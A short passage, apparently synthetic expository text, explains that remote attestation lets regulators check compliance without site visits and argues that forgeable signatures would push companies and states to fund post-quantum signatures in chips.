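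Remote attestation became attractive partly because it was expected to let regulators check compliance without entering a facility. If its signatures could be forged, regulators would have to ask for more site visits and sensors. Companies and states that want to avoid inspections therefore have a strong reason to pay for post-quantum signatures in their chips.
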